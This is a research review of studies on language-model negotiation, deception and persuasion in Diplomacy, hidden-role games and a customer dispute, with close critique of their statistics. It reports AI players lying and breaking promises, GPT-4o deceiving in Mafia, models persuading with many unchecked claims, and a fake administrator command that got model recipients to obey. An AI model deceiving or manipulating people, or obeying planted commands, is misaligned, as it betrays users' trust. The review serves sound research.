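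Experts checked the detector on 4,792 messages. It flagged 39, and they agreed with 20 of those flags, for a precision of 0.51. It missed 8 of the 28 messages that the experts considered lies, for a recall of 0.71. If the detector makes the same errors on everyone's messages, the true gap is, if anything, wider than the reported one. But some of its known errors could be more common on people's messages. For example, it sometimes invents a move when a player accepts a proposal with a short answer such as "Sure", and people in a hurry probably give many short answers. The gap would disappear if only a quarter of the flags on messages between people were right, compared with half of those on Cicero's.

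The choice of denominator matters at least as much. The detector found almost the same number of broken commitments per player per game, 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people. But Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people sent about 107, so its rate per message is about half theirs. Extra messages that contain no promises lower this rate without making a player more honest. The most useful denominator would be the number of commitments each side made, which the study does not give.

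This also bears on a harsher judgement by Jonathan May, who worked on the audit. He told USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* that what Cicero says over a game is "garbage" and doesn't reflect what it is doing. Cicero could say little of value despite its low rate of broken commitments, because a vague message can't break a commitment. In one conversation that the researchers print, one player complains that it's "very hard to coordinate with silence", and the other answers with enthusiasm and questions before naming any move.

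The detector also misses lies that don't mention a move. In one game, Cicero, as Turkey, proposed an alliance, and the human playing Italy replied "Of course!" without meaning it. In another, a player for England wrote "Yeah I am holding London", marked the message as true, and then moved the army to Edinburgh. That player had presumably changed their mind, as Cicero's designers say Cicero does when it breaks its word.

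### Lies and suspicion

People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, 273 to Cicero and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7 and 0.6 percent of all the messages that people sent, but people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Lies made up 5.3 percent of the messages to Cicero and 2.0 percent of the messages to other people, so the rate was between two and three times as high with Cicero, rather than six times.

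The researchers suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold grudges. They would have been right, because Cicero's planner considers only how messages bear on the current turn's moves, not how they affect a relationship. People might also have felt less guilty about lying to a program, or been at war with it more often.

People nevertheless suspected Cicero more than each other, marking 14.4 percent of its messages as lies compared with 7.1 percent of other people's. Nearly all their suspicions of each other were probably wrong, since senders had marked only 5 of the 162 suspected messages as lies, out of 45 lies in total. About 3 percent of these suspicions were therefore right, and picking messages at random would have given 2 percent. Cicero's messages have no sender marks, so nobody can calculate how many suspicions of it were right, and the 14.4 percent can't be used to estimate how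 often it lied.

Expert labels do not settle which messages were lies, because the experts mostly disagreed with both senders and recipients. In a sample from four games, senders marked 75 of 1,611 messages as lies and the experts labelled 16, but only 3 messages were on both lists. In a similar sample, recipients suspected 289 of 1,868 messages and the experts labelled 12, with 5 on both lists. This is partly because the experts could compare a message with the orders that followed, while only the sender knew what they intended when writing it. The detector's precision of 0.51 therefore measures its agreement with one of several conflicting standards.

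Answers to a survey after the games were consistent with suspicion of the AI players. Participants agreed that human players communicated transparently in 45 percent of responses, but agreed that the AI players did in only 17 percent. They disagreed with the statement "I enjoy talking with the AIs" in just over half of the responses.

### Could players spot the bot?

People guessed which opponents were bots with an average F-score of 0.58 after the first round of moves and 0.81 by the end. People playing Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and returning players did better. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know such programs exist.

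The final score is less impressive than it looks, because most of the opponents were bots. The F-score combines precision P (the share of a player's "bot" guesses that are right) and recall R (the share of bots that they find):

F = 2PR / (P + R)

In a game with three humans, each faces four Ciceros and two other humans. A player who labels all six opponents as bots has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F-score of 0.80. The same guess gives an F-score of 0.91 in a game with two humans and 0.67 in a game with four. The average F-score across the 69 human seats would be between 0.76 and 0.81, depending on how many games of each size there were. These figures assume that the researchers scored players on identifying Cicero rather than humans, as their description suggests.

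The players' scores started at 0.58, so they were not simply guessing "bot" every time. Their scores rose during the games, and experience helped, so they were learning something, but part of it could have been that there were more bots than they had expected. In the survey, 29 percent of responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs" and 33 percent disagreed. The share of humans that players correctly recognised as human would be a much better measure of whether Cicero stands out.

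Whether a model passes for a person depends on the conditions as much as on the model, so even a perfect score in the audit would be consistent with the league result. People in the league were not looking for a bot and failed to notice one, while those in the audit knew about the bots, had twice as long per turn, and had to guess who was a bot.

### Detecting an offer that is too good

If people catch only one lie in nine, a program might help them catch more. *Should I Trust You?*, by several of the same researchers, tests CTRL-D, a detector that looks for offers that are too good to be true. CTRL-D uses Cicero's planner to estimate what each player would gain or lose.

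The detector first extracts the proposal from a message, meaning the move the sender wants from the recipient and the move the sender promises in return. It then calculates three values. Let V be a player's expected future reward. The first item in brackets is what the recipient does, and the second is what the sender does.

- **Bait:** V of recipient (accepts, keeps promise) − V of recipient (own plan, keeps promise)
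- **Switch:** V of recipient (accepts, keeps promise) − V of recipient (accepts, betrays)
- **Edge:** V of sender (accepts, betrays) − V of sender (own plan, betrays)

In the paper's example, a weak Austria asks its ally Italy for support in Serbia but really wants to get into Trieste. Suppose Italy's prospects are worth 20 if it helps and Austria is honest, 16 if it follows its own plan instead, and 10 if it helps and Austria cheats. The bait is the 4 Italy gains by helping an honest Austria rather than following its own plan, and the switch is the 10 it loses if Austria cheats instead of being honest. If cheating is worth 15 to Austria with Italy's help and 8 without it, Austria gains 7 from the trick, which is the edge.

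A small neural network uses these three values and a numerical representation of the message's text to predict whether the message is a lie. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from the twelve games in which players had marked their own lies.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| CTRL-D with proposals corrected by hand | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Earlier neural network trained on the same games | 0.26 | 0.17 |
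| Llama-3.1-8B, asked directly | 0.10 | 0.55 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages as lies and was right about 19 of them, but it missed 61 other lies. Llama found more than half of the lies, but it flagged almost half of all the messages. Ten percent of the messages it flagged were lies, which is barely better than choosing at random, since 8 percent of all the test messages were lies. Llama often treated any difference between a player's offer and the moves Cicero predicted as proof of a lie, although players usually have several reasonable moves.

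The researchers wanted to maximise recall because they thought a warning should at least make a player stop and think. Instead, their detector is usually right when it flags a lie but seldom flags one. Most of the lies it missed (41 of 61) contained no explicit proposal, so it had nothing to calculate. It misses false promises of friendship and invented excuses, and would have missed Italy's "Of course!"

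Its one false alarm came when Germany told Russia about an Austrian plan against Warsaw, recommended a Russian move into Galicia and promised not to interfere. Germany could have gained by betraying Russia that turn, but it kept its word. The three values measure whether a player would gain by lying, and in Diplomacy this is also true of many players who make honest offers, because trusting an ally means giving them a chance to cheat.

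The precision of 0.95 is also based on only 20 flags. In a larger collection of games between people and Cicero, the detector flagged 1.4 percent of messages. Human reviewers compared the flagged promises with the senders' orders and agreed with 73 percent of the flags. A person in the 2024 audit received about 134 messages per game, so at a flag rate of 1.4 percent they would get about two warnings per game, and about one warning in four would be about an honest player. *Should I Trust You?* did not test whether such warnings would help anyone in a live game and leaves that to future work.

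## Newer models and other dialogue games

Cicero dates from 2022, and the models in the matched-position test have at most 24 billion parameters. Larger general-purpose models can now play a whole game of Diplomacy without any training on it. Researchers have also compared newer models with people in a dispute over an online purchase, in party games about hidden traitors, and in political persuasion. These studies help show whether the differences found in Diplomacy are specific to small models or to that game.

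### Diplomacy without special training

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, describe software that lets any chat model play the full game. The software gives each model a text description of the board, the enemies and unclaimed supply centres nearest to each of its units, and a list of every legal order. Each model keeps a private diary and rates its relationship with every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.

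The researchers tested more than a dozen models. Each played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Players exchanged three rounds of messages before each set of orders, and no game went past 1925. A model's score was the sum of the year it survived to, its number of supply centres and a bonus for winning early. Larger models tended to score higher.

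The models formed alliances and made enemies. They usually rated each other as neutral at the start, and their ratings moved towards the extremes as the game went on. A model that gained centres tended to have worse relationships, as a growing power does among people.

OpenAI's o3 was an exception, because other powers still rated it favourably when it had a large army. Moonshot's Kimi-K2, the other top scorer, was much less popular. Without negotiation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), but with negotiation it led by 0.65 (p = 0.79). Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. This would also fit o1's losses in SPIN-Bench once its opponents could talk. But judging by the p-values, the drop in o3's lead is well within the margin of error, so negotiation may not have hurt o3 at all.

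The models' play also depended heavily on their instructions. With a plain prompt, Mistral-Small ordered 59 percent of its units to stay where they were. A prompt that included "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards" helped cut this to 24 percent. Similar changes raised Devstral-Small's record as France from three wins in ten games to nine. A model that seems timid compared with human players may therefore just need a different prompt.

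### Which promises the models broke

Duffy and colleagues also counted the promises that four models broke, using eight games per model. GPT-4o read the messages and picked out the promise it was most confident about. A second copy of GPT-4o then checked that promise against the next orders. The table gives the percentage of each kind of promise that the models broke.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
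|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

All four models broke most of their promises to attack or give support, and kept most of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models understand strategic cost and break the promises that would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that some promises are easier to keep. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, whereas giving support requires one exact order, written correctly. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders in the main benchmark, so some of the broken promises may have been mistakes in writing orders, but such mistakes are too rare to explain most of them.

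Across all kinds of promise, the share broken ranged from 35 percent for Gemini to 51 percent for Kimi-K2. Kimi-K2's rate is higher partly because it promised joint attacks about twice as often as Gemini, but with Gemini's mix of promises it would still have broken about 48 percent. The two models therefore seem to differ in reliability, at least as judged by GPT-4o.

The evidence for GPT-4o's accuracy is thin. The researchers had it label 50 messages at three levels of randomness, and the labels agreed 84 percent of the time. A model can repeat the same mistake at every level, so this mostly shows that GPT-4o is fairly consistent.

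These rates can't be compared with the 1.5 percent for people in the audit of Cicero, which is a share of all messages, not just promises. The two studies therefore don't show whether models are less reliable than people.

### Six measures of negotiation style

Yao and colleagues studied the style of untuned models in more detail. They used a model judge to score 1,864 messages from Diplomacy games among six models on six measures. Every model scored above 0.98 on one measure, whether a message fits the strategy the sender had stated. The table shows the other five.

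| Model | Proposals accepted | Mutual deals per one-sided deal | Peaceful messages per hostile message | Mentions others' perspectives | Makes conditional offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.67 | 100.0 | 9.26 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| o1-preview | 0.48 | 27.3 | 2.04 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.44 | 166.0 | 2.76 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.42 | 5.6 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.41 | 43.0 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
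| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 36.6 | 3.16 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

The models differ so much that a result about one model's style is a poor guide to how language models negotiate in general. DeepSeek-R1 makes conditional offers (such as promising support if the other player leaves Norway alone) more than ten times as often as GPT-4o. It also sends slightly more hostile messages than peaceful ones, unlike o1.

Some of the ratios are very sensitive to small changes in labelling. Six models sent 1,864 messages, or about 310 each, so GPT-4-turbo's ratio of 166 probably means that the judge labelled 166 proposals as mutual and only one as one-sided. In that case, one more one-sided label would have cut the ratio by about half.

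Yao and colleagues conclude that the models lack the flexibility of skilled human negotiators. Their main results include no human figures for any of the six measures, so this conclusion is not based on a measured comparison. They compare models with people in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can give only restricted hints. The best model, o1, averaged between 14 and 16 points out of 25, depending on the number of players. They report that no model reached even the bottom quarter of scores in 54,977 human games. But Hanabi allows no free conversation, so it tests coordination more than negotiation.

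Games among models also can't show how people would respond to the same messages. In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues made every other power regard Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey how to win the others over. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness did almost nothing. Lies improved the other side's rating of Turkey 11 percent of the time. A fake administrator's command, which ordered the recipient to obey and to reply "Yes, my liege", worked 31 percent of the time. The recipients were all copies of Mistral-Small, and a human player would be more likely to show the command to the other players than to obey it.

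### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, compared whole conversations between models with those between people. In their scenario, a buyer has ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. Each has posted a nasty review of the other. They argue over a refund, the reviews and an apology until one accepts an offer or walks away.

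The human data consist of 248 role-played conversations. The researchers simulated 250 more with each of four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The same model played both sides of each simulated conversation. The prompt gave each side its priorities and a personality, described by 15 adjectives covering the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). The researchers drew the personalities to match their distribution among the human participants.

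To compare strategies, they sorted statements into kinds such as proposals, concessions, facts, threats and appeals to rules. Each conversation then has a profile, the share of its statements that are of each kind. They measured the difference between two profiles, p and q, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

It is 0 if the profiles are identical and 1 if they have no kind of statement in common. People differ among themselves, so the researchers compared the average divergence between a model's conversation and a human one with the average between two human ones:

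strategy gap = | average JSD (human, human) − average JSD (model, human) |

They measured anger in a similar way. A classifier scored the anger in each turn, producing a curve for each conversation. They compared the curves using dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes two curves to line them up and then measures how much they differ. They also compared the total area under the curves, which reflects the amount of anger.

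The first row of the table gives the human averages. In the other rows, the strategy column and the two anger columns give gaps, so smaller numbers there are more human-like.

| | Strategy | Anger over time | Amount of anger | Rounds | Ended in a walk-away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.127 | 0.86 | 0.286 | 5.5 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.103 | 0.195 | 0.183 | 6.6 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.125 | 0.465 | 0.186 | 8.3 | 18% |
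| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.102 | 0.345 | 0.212 | 11.6 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.018 | 0.363 | 0.367 | 7.3 | 0% |

Claude's mix of strategies, such as threats and concessions, was by far the closest to people's, while GPT-4.1's anger rose and fell most like theirs. All four models showed more anger than people, and Claude showed more than twice as much. Yet Claude almost never walked away from a deal, while about one in eight human conversations ended that way.

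Word counts gave yet another ranking. Of the four, Claude differed most from people in its use of words that the researchers associated with these strategies, such as words about power and politeness. This is a reason for caution about the word counts in the Diplomacy comparison too, since the same strategy can be expressed in very different words.

### What a small gap can hide

A model can have a gap of zero without behaving like people. Suppose half of the people make cooperative statements 40 percent of the time and the other half 60 percent of the time. Two people picked at random differ by 10 points on average. A model that makes cooperative statements exactly 50 percent of the time differs from everyone by 10 points, so its gap is zero, even though its rate matches neither group's and never varies as people's rates do.

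The models' conversations varied less than people's. Some human pairs were furious throughout and others were calm from the start. The models' anger changed in more similar ways over a conversation, although GPT-4.1 and Claude varied more than the other two. Someone who practised for difficult conversations against one of these models would meet a narrower range of opponents than among people.

The strategy labels also have weaknesses. GPT-4.1 assigned them, including those for its own conversations. Its labels were 81 percent accurate on 25 human conversations, judged against a standard that human annotators made by marking GPT-4o's labels as correct or incorrect. The annotators had earlier failed to agree when they labelled the statements themselves. Seeing a plausible label first may have made them more lenient.

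The anger scores may partly reflect the subject of the quarrel. In a conversation between two copies of Claude, the buyer writes, "I understand we both feel hurt, so I could remove my review", and asks for an apology in return. The classifier gave this turn an anger score of 0.83, possibly because of words such as "hurt" and "terrible names". If so, a model that politely restates its grievances in every turn would get a higher anger score than a person who types "fine, whatever".

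Kwon and colleagues report that every gap is statistically significant. But the strategy gap compares 248 human conversations with 250 simulated ones, which gives 62,000 overlapping pairs, and almost any difference will be significant in a test that assumes the pairs are independent. The difference between Claude's 0.018 and the other models' 0.102 or more is better evidence than the p-values.

### Personality prompts

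Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, tested whether traits such as agreeableness, when assigned by a prompt, predict a model's behaviour in the same ways that they predict people's. They used the same dispute, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. For people and for each model, they estimated how the speaker's and partner's traits predicted nine measures of behaviour, including the final score, accepting an offer, and answering hostility with hostility.

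Personality traits mostly didn't affect the models the way they affected people. No trait predicted how well people scored, but in all three models the more agreeable speaker got a worse deal. The set-up may partly explain this, because the researchers had agreeable models put more weight on getting an apology, to copy a tendency they had found in people. People high in neuroticism were less likely to accept an offer, but no model reproduced this. Extraverted people made more competitive statements, and so did extraverted versions of Gemini and GPT-4o mini. Claude showed no such effect, although its mix of strategies had been the most humanlike in the earlier study.

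The human results in this comparison are less reliable than they look. Nine measures and ten traits (five for each speaker) make 90 tests, so four or five would be significant by chance at the usual threshold. Seven were significant for people, and two of those are the same finding. When a conversation ends in a deal, one side accepts and the other doesn't, so if neurotic people accept less often, their partners must accept more often. This is enough to explain the partners' higher acceptance rate, though the researchers suggest that people may be appeasing neurotic partners.

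They also count a model as matching people when neither shows a significant effect. This is weak evidence of a match, because an effect can fail to reach significance when there is too little data. GPT-4o mini had 18 significant effects, more than any other model, but it also had 500 simulated conversations, twice as many as the other models.

People and models differ more clearly in how their strategies change during a conversation. People began by establishing the facts, then moved on to needs, proposals and concessions. The models tended to make proposals from the start and to concede earlier. Claude came closest to the human sequence, with fewer facts and more concessions as the conversation went on. Whatever a model's personality prompt, it is odd for it to offer a compromise before anyone has agreed on what happened, when it has just been accused of dishonesty.

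### Hidden-role games

In Mafia, also called Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and kill someone each night. By day, everyone discusses who the killers are and votes to eliminate a suspect. Mafia resembles the deceptive side of Diplomacy more than the jersey dispute does, because the mafia players have to lie to survive.

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared 35 games of Mafia played by copies of GPT-4o with 28 played by people. They asked another model, GPT-4-turbo, to name the two mafia players from each transcript. It identified at least one of them in 52.3 percent of the GPT-4o transcripts and 58.6 percent of the human ones. The researchers conclude that models are better at deception than people.

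The difference is too small to support this. The percentages come from 111 GPT-4o transcripts and 87 human ones, but many of these overlap because the researchers used each game several times, stopping after successive days. Even if the transcripts were independent, the 6.3-point difference would be less than one standard error. Random guessing also did slightly worse on the GPT-4o games (37.8 percent, compared with 40.3), which accounts for some of the gap. According to the abstract, the result was the same on every day of the game, but on the fourth day the detector did better on GPT-4o, at 78 percent compared with 62.5, though this is based on only nine GPT-4o games and eight human ones.

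The researchers also report that a GPT-4o game contained nearly 30,000 words, while a human game contained about 430. The human players typed about six words at a time, which gave the detector little text to analyze but also gave the liars little room to build a story. GPT-4o's mafia had to blend in with other copies of GPT-4o, which write in the same style. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o could fool human players, because none played with it.

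*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people played Avalon with a language model. Four good players try to complete three quests, and two evil players try to make the quests fail. The good players don't know who is evil. The players argue about whom to send on each quest, and a single evil player in the group sent can ruin it.

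The researchers' agent, GRAIL, won 67 percent of its games against novices. Participants rated its contributions above those of agents based on reasoning models, and in many cases above those of human teammates. Like Cicero, GRAIL uses components outside the language model for strategy. A separate probability model, trained on more than 100,000 games without their chat, estimates who is evil from the teams, votes and results. The language model writes the messages and can nudge those estimates based on the discussion. A fixed rule then approves a quest only if every member is more likely good than evil.

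GRAIL's wins are therefore weak evidence of how well a language model argues on its own. GRAIL also plays only on the good side, so it has to detect lies but never needs to tell one. In games with no people, teams of GRAIL won 75 percent of the time as the good side, and teams of DeepSeek-R1 won 71 percent. A large reasoning model can therefore do almost as well without GRAIL's extra components, though it produces more than ten times as much text.

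Other recent work on these games uses only models. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) lets models remember earlier games of Avalon, so players can acquire reputations. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) looks for signs of deception in Werewolf messages that models wrote in Chinese. Research summarised in *Lies We Can See* (2026) found that models playing Among Us deceive mostly by being evasive and seldom by stating outright falsehoods. Some top Diplomacy players also deceive mostly by evasion.

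### Persuading voters and donors

When Cicero tried to persuade people in Diplomacy, it succeeded about half as often as other people did. Newer models do far better in ordinary conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were chatting with. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation, chose the topics and could win up to £1,000.

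The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study how the AI system would have replied in their earlier conversations, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. Limiting the AI system to the debaters' speed and length, roughly 50 words every minute and a half, closed the gap. Without the limit, the systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could barely tell which claims were false.

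In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

### Why a rival is harder to persuade

Participants in these experiments lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and donors lose a pound at most, but a Diplomacy player who accepts a bad suggestion can lose a province or the game. The player also knows that the person making the suggestion wants to win at their expense, and several other players may be urging them to do something else.

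The models' main advantage, a large supply of facts, is also worth less in Diplomacy. Players can all see the whole board, so they can tell each other little about it. The most valuable information is what other players plan to do, which a model can only learn by talking to them. False claims are also riskier than in the persuasion experiments, where nobody came back to complain about them. A broken promise of support becomes obvious when the players reveal their orders, and the victim can warn everyone else.

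The game's time limit and number of opponents could favour a model. A person has ten minutes to talk to six opponents, or about 100 seconds for each, which is roughly how long the debaters took to write one message. A model can write to all six at once. But Cicero had this advantage and sent about twice as many messages as people did, without persuading them more often.

The other is that persuasion in Diplomacy only has to last until the orders are due. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would be a serious weakness in a political campaign.

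The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Cicero may have persuaded people poorly because its language model was small, because players knew that bots were present, or because rivals are hard to persuade. Testing a newer model in the audit's format, with each player's plan recorded before the conversation, would help separate these explanations.

The persuasion experiments included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all from 2026, and ended on 13 May, so they don't cover later releases. In the studies described here, the only AI systems that played games against people were Cicero, from 2022, and GRAIL, from 2025. The newer models in the Diplomacy tests, such as o3 and Kimi-K2, played only against other models. Hackenburg and colleagues say experienced negotiators are among the groups that might do better against AI than the people they tested.

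## Fine-tuning on human negotiation messages

Chatbots negotiate in the style their developers trained into them, so further training on players' own messages might make them negotiate more like people. Li and colleagues used human replies from webDiplomacy to fine-tune each of the three models from their matched-position test, then repeated the test.

### The training examples

Li and colleagues wanted the models to learn from effective negotiators, so they kept only the dialogue from phases in which a player gained supply centres. This left 18,420 turns, and they set aside 10 percent to monitor training. The filter probably applied to the player who wrote the reply, because one of their charts shows changes in the recipient's centres.

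Each example consists of an instruction, a message and a person's reply to it. The instruction tells the model to negotiate so that the other player makes moves that benefit it. In the example that the paper prints, one player offers an alliance against England but wants Sweden. The other answers, "I like the DMZ, but we'll have to see about Sweden", and says that it depends on England and France. (A DMZ, or demilitarised zone, is an area that two players agree to keep empty.)

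Training raises the probability of the human reply one word at a time. Let x be the instruction and the message, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the words of the reply. The model learns by reducing this quantity:

loss = −[log p(w₁ | x) + log p(w₂ | x, w₁) + log p(w₃ | x, w₁, w₂) + …]

Here p(w₂ | x, w₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second word, given x and the first word. The loss has no term for tactics, so if a model's rate of apologies moves towards the human rate, this is a side effect of predicting players' words better.

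### How LoRA changes a model

A language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA, the cheaper method that Li and colleagues used, leaves each original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

Llama-3.1-8B contains matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers each. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many as W. Their product is the same size as W, so it can adjust every number in W, but only through combinations of eight patterns. The number of patterns is called the rank. A low rank saves memory and limits how much fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour.

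Li and colleagues don't give the rank they used. They applied LoRA to all layers, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.00001. LoRA users often choose rates at least ten times higher. The rate rose over the first 100 updates and then fell along a cosine curve. Each update used 128 examples, so one pass through the training data would take about 130 updates, and the rate would be rising for most of them. The number of passes is unclear, because Li and colleagues mention three but say training was not limited to them. Each run took 20 to 24 hours on four graphics processors.

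With these settings, a small effect could mean either that the models have little to learn from human messages or that the training was too light for them to learn much. Results at several ranks and learning rates would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper describes only one set-up.

### Tactics moved towards the human profile

The style distance from human messages fell for all three models. The R1-distilled model, which started furthest away, improved the most, by 2.2 percent in cosine distance. Magistral, which started closest, improved by 0.7 percent. This order is unsurprising, since a model that starts further away has more room to improve.

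These figures could be either percentage points or shares of the original distance. If they are shares, almost 98 percent of the R1-distilled model's gap remained. If they are points, its cosine distance fell by 0.022, and how much of the gap that closed depends on the starting distance. Li and colleagues give no margin of error for either figure.

After fine-tuning, use of rapport, compliments and apologies moved closest to human rates, while the gaps on personal thoughts and reassurance remained. The paper reports improvement on most of the social tactics in one place and on all eight tactics in another.

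The result for apologies may partly reflect errors by the judge, which seems to have labelled some of the models' polite messages as apologies. In the earlier example, a polite model apologised in 4 percent of its messages, but the judge reported 12.8 percent because it wrongly flagged a tenth of the others. If tuning makes the prose blunter and halves that error rate, the reported rate falls to 8.0 percent. The model would then appear to have moved about halfway towards the human figure of 3.7 percent, even though it apologised as often as before.

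Li and colleagues also argue that the convergence helps validate the eight tactics as measures of human negotiation. But the same judge labeled the messages before and after tuning, so any systematic mistakes it makes are in both sets of labels. Labels from people who didn't know which messages came from a tuned model would be a better test.

The test phases come from the same 4,000 games as the training turns, and Li and colleagues don't report keeping the two apart. A tuned model could therefore have been trained on the human reply to a position in the test. Testing only on games that weren't used for training would rule this out.

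### What the tuned models write

In the printed messages, the R1-distilled model mostly praised the alliance before tuning and names more moves afterwards. Li and colleagues describe its new messages as explicit plans with commitments. In one, it agrees to a joint attack on Russia, writes "I will move my army from Belgium to Moscow", and promises to send a fleet from Kiel to St Petersburg. Neither move is possible in one turn. Moscow is inland, so even a convoy couldn't take the army there from Belgium, and St Petersburg is several moves from Kiel.

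The tuned Llama model greets its partner with "Grazie mille, Turkey", the kind of joke players make. In another message, it proposes a move into "the Middle East", which isn't a province on the board. One of its replies, which is closer to real table talk, suggests that one player cut support from Greece while the other cuts support from Constantinople.

Magistral changed less. Before tuning, it proposed to "finalize these moves and reassess after the next phase". After tuning, it still proposed to "finalize our move orders" and suggested that the players "reassess after this turn". It also thanked an ally for their "continued partnership", a phrase more typical of business letters than of Diplomacy games.

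The tuned models also didn't learn to write as briefly as people, at least in the few messages printed in the paper. The human messages average 2.5 sentences. Llama's average rose from about 2.3 to 3.3 and Magistral's from 4.5 to 5.0, while the R1-distilled model's stayed at 3.6. A model that had learned much from short human replies should write shorter ones. The paper also reports that Llama's messages grew longer. As in the original test, a change in length alone can change the style distance.

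### Word counts give a less favourable result

Li and colleagues also checked whether the models' vocabulary became more like people's, using the same three groups of words. The table shows the average rates, and its last column compares the printed rates before and after tuning.

| Model | Words | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Ethos | 0.317 | 0.455 | 0.438 | Closer |
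| Llama | Logos | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.270 | Closer |
| Llama | Pathos | 0.184 | 0.138 | 0.138 | None visible (not significant) |
| Magistral | Ethos | 0.317 | 0.505 | 0.513 | Further |
| Magistral | Logos | 0.253 | 0.181 | 0.176 | Further |
| Magistral | Pathos | 0.184 | 0.154 | 0.156 | Closer |
| R1-distilled | Ethos | 0.317 | 0.630 | 0.642 | Further |
| R1-distilled | Logos | 0.253 | 0.179 | 0.185 | Closer |
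| R1-distilled | Pathos | 0.184 | 0.205 | 0.206 | Further (not significant) |

The paper counts six of the nine changes as moves towards people and three as moves away. Two of the six are not significant, and one of those two seems to be mislabelled. The R1-distilled model already used more pathos words than people did, and its rate went up, yet the table labels the change "closer". Of the seven significant changes, four are towards people and three are away.

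Llama improved the most. Its gap from people on ethos words shrank from 0.138 to 0.121, about 12 percent, and its gap on logos words shrank by nearly half. When the three word groups are combined into one Euclidean distance, Llama's gap falls from 0.149 to 0.131, while Magistral's rises from 0.204 to 0.212 and the R1-distilled model's from 0.322 to 0.333. The model whose tactics improved most by the judge's count moved slightly away from people in its choice of words.

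All of these changes are small. The largest has a Cohen's d of 0.12, well below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen reply from the tuned Llama would have a lower rate of ethos words than one from the original about 53 percent of the time.

The table's caption mentions an unexplained swap, which matters more for the effect of tuning than for the original comparison with people. The printed column order is probably the intended one, because it matches the directions the paper reports in every row that can be checked except the mislabelled one. If the columns are the wrong way round, every change reverses, and tuning moved Llama's vocabulary away from people's.

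The p-values are puzzling too. Li and colleagues say that they used the same replies as in the tactics analysis, which had 1,000 phases and one reply to each. For the R1-distilled model's ethos words, they report a d of 0.064 and a p-value of 0.000005, which corresponds to a difference of about 4.56 standard errors. With two groups of equal size, the number of replies in each would have to be:

n ≈ 2 × (4.56 / 0.064)² ≈ 10,000

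Similar calculations for the other two models give about 20,000. The extra replies may have come from resampling or repeated attempts at the same phases. Either way, they would not be independent, so the p-values would be too small.

### Learning from players who gained centres

Training on successful turns encourages the models to imitate successful negotiation, which may conflict with resembling players in general, the group the test compares them with. The conflict may be mild, because tactics were only weakly related to gains in the webDiplomacy games. Selecting successful turns also changes which situations the models learn from, and that could matter more.

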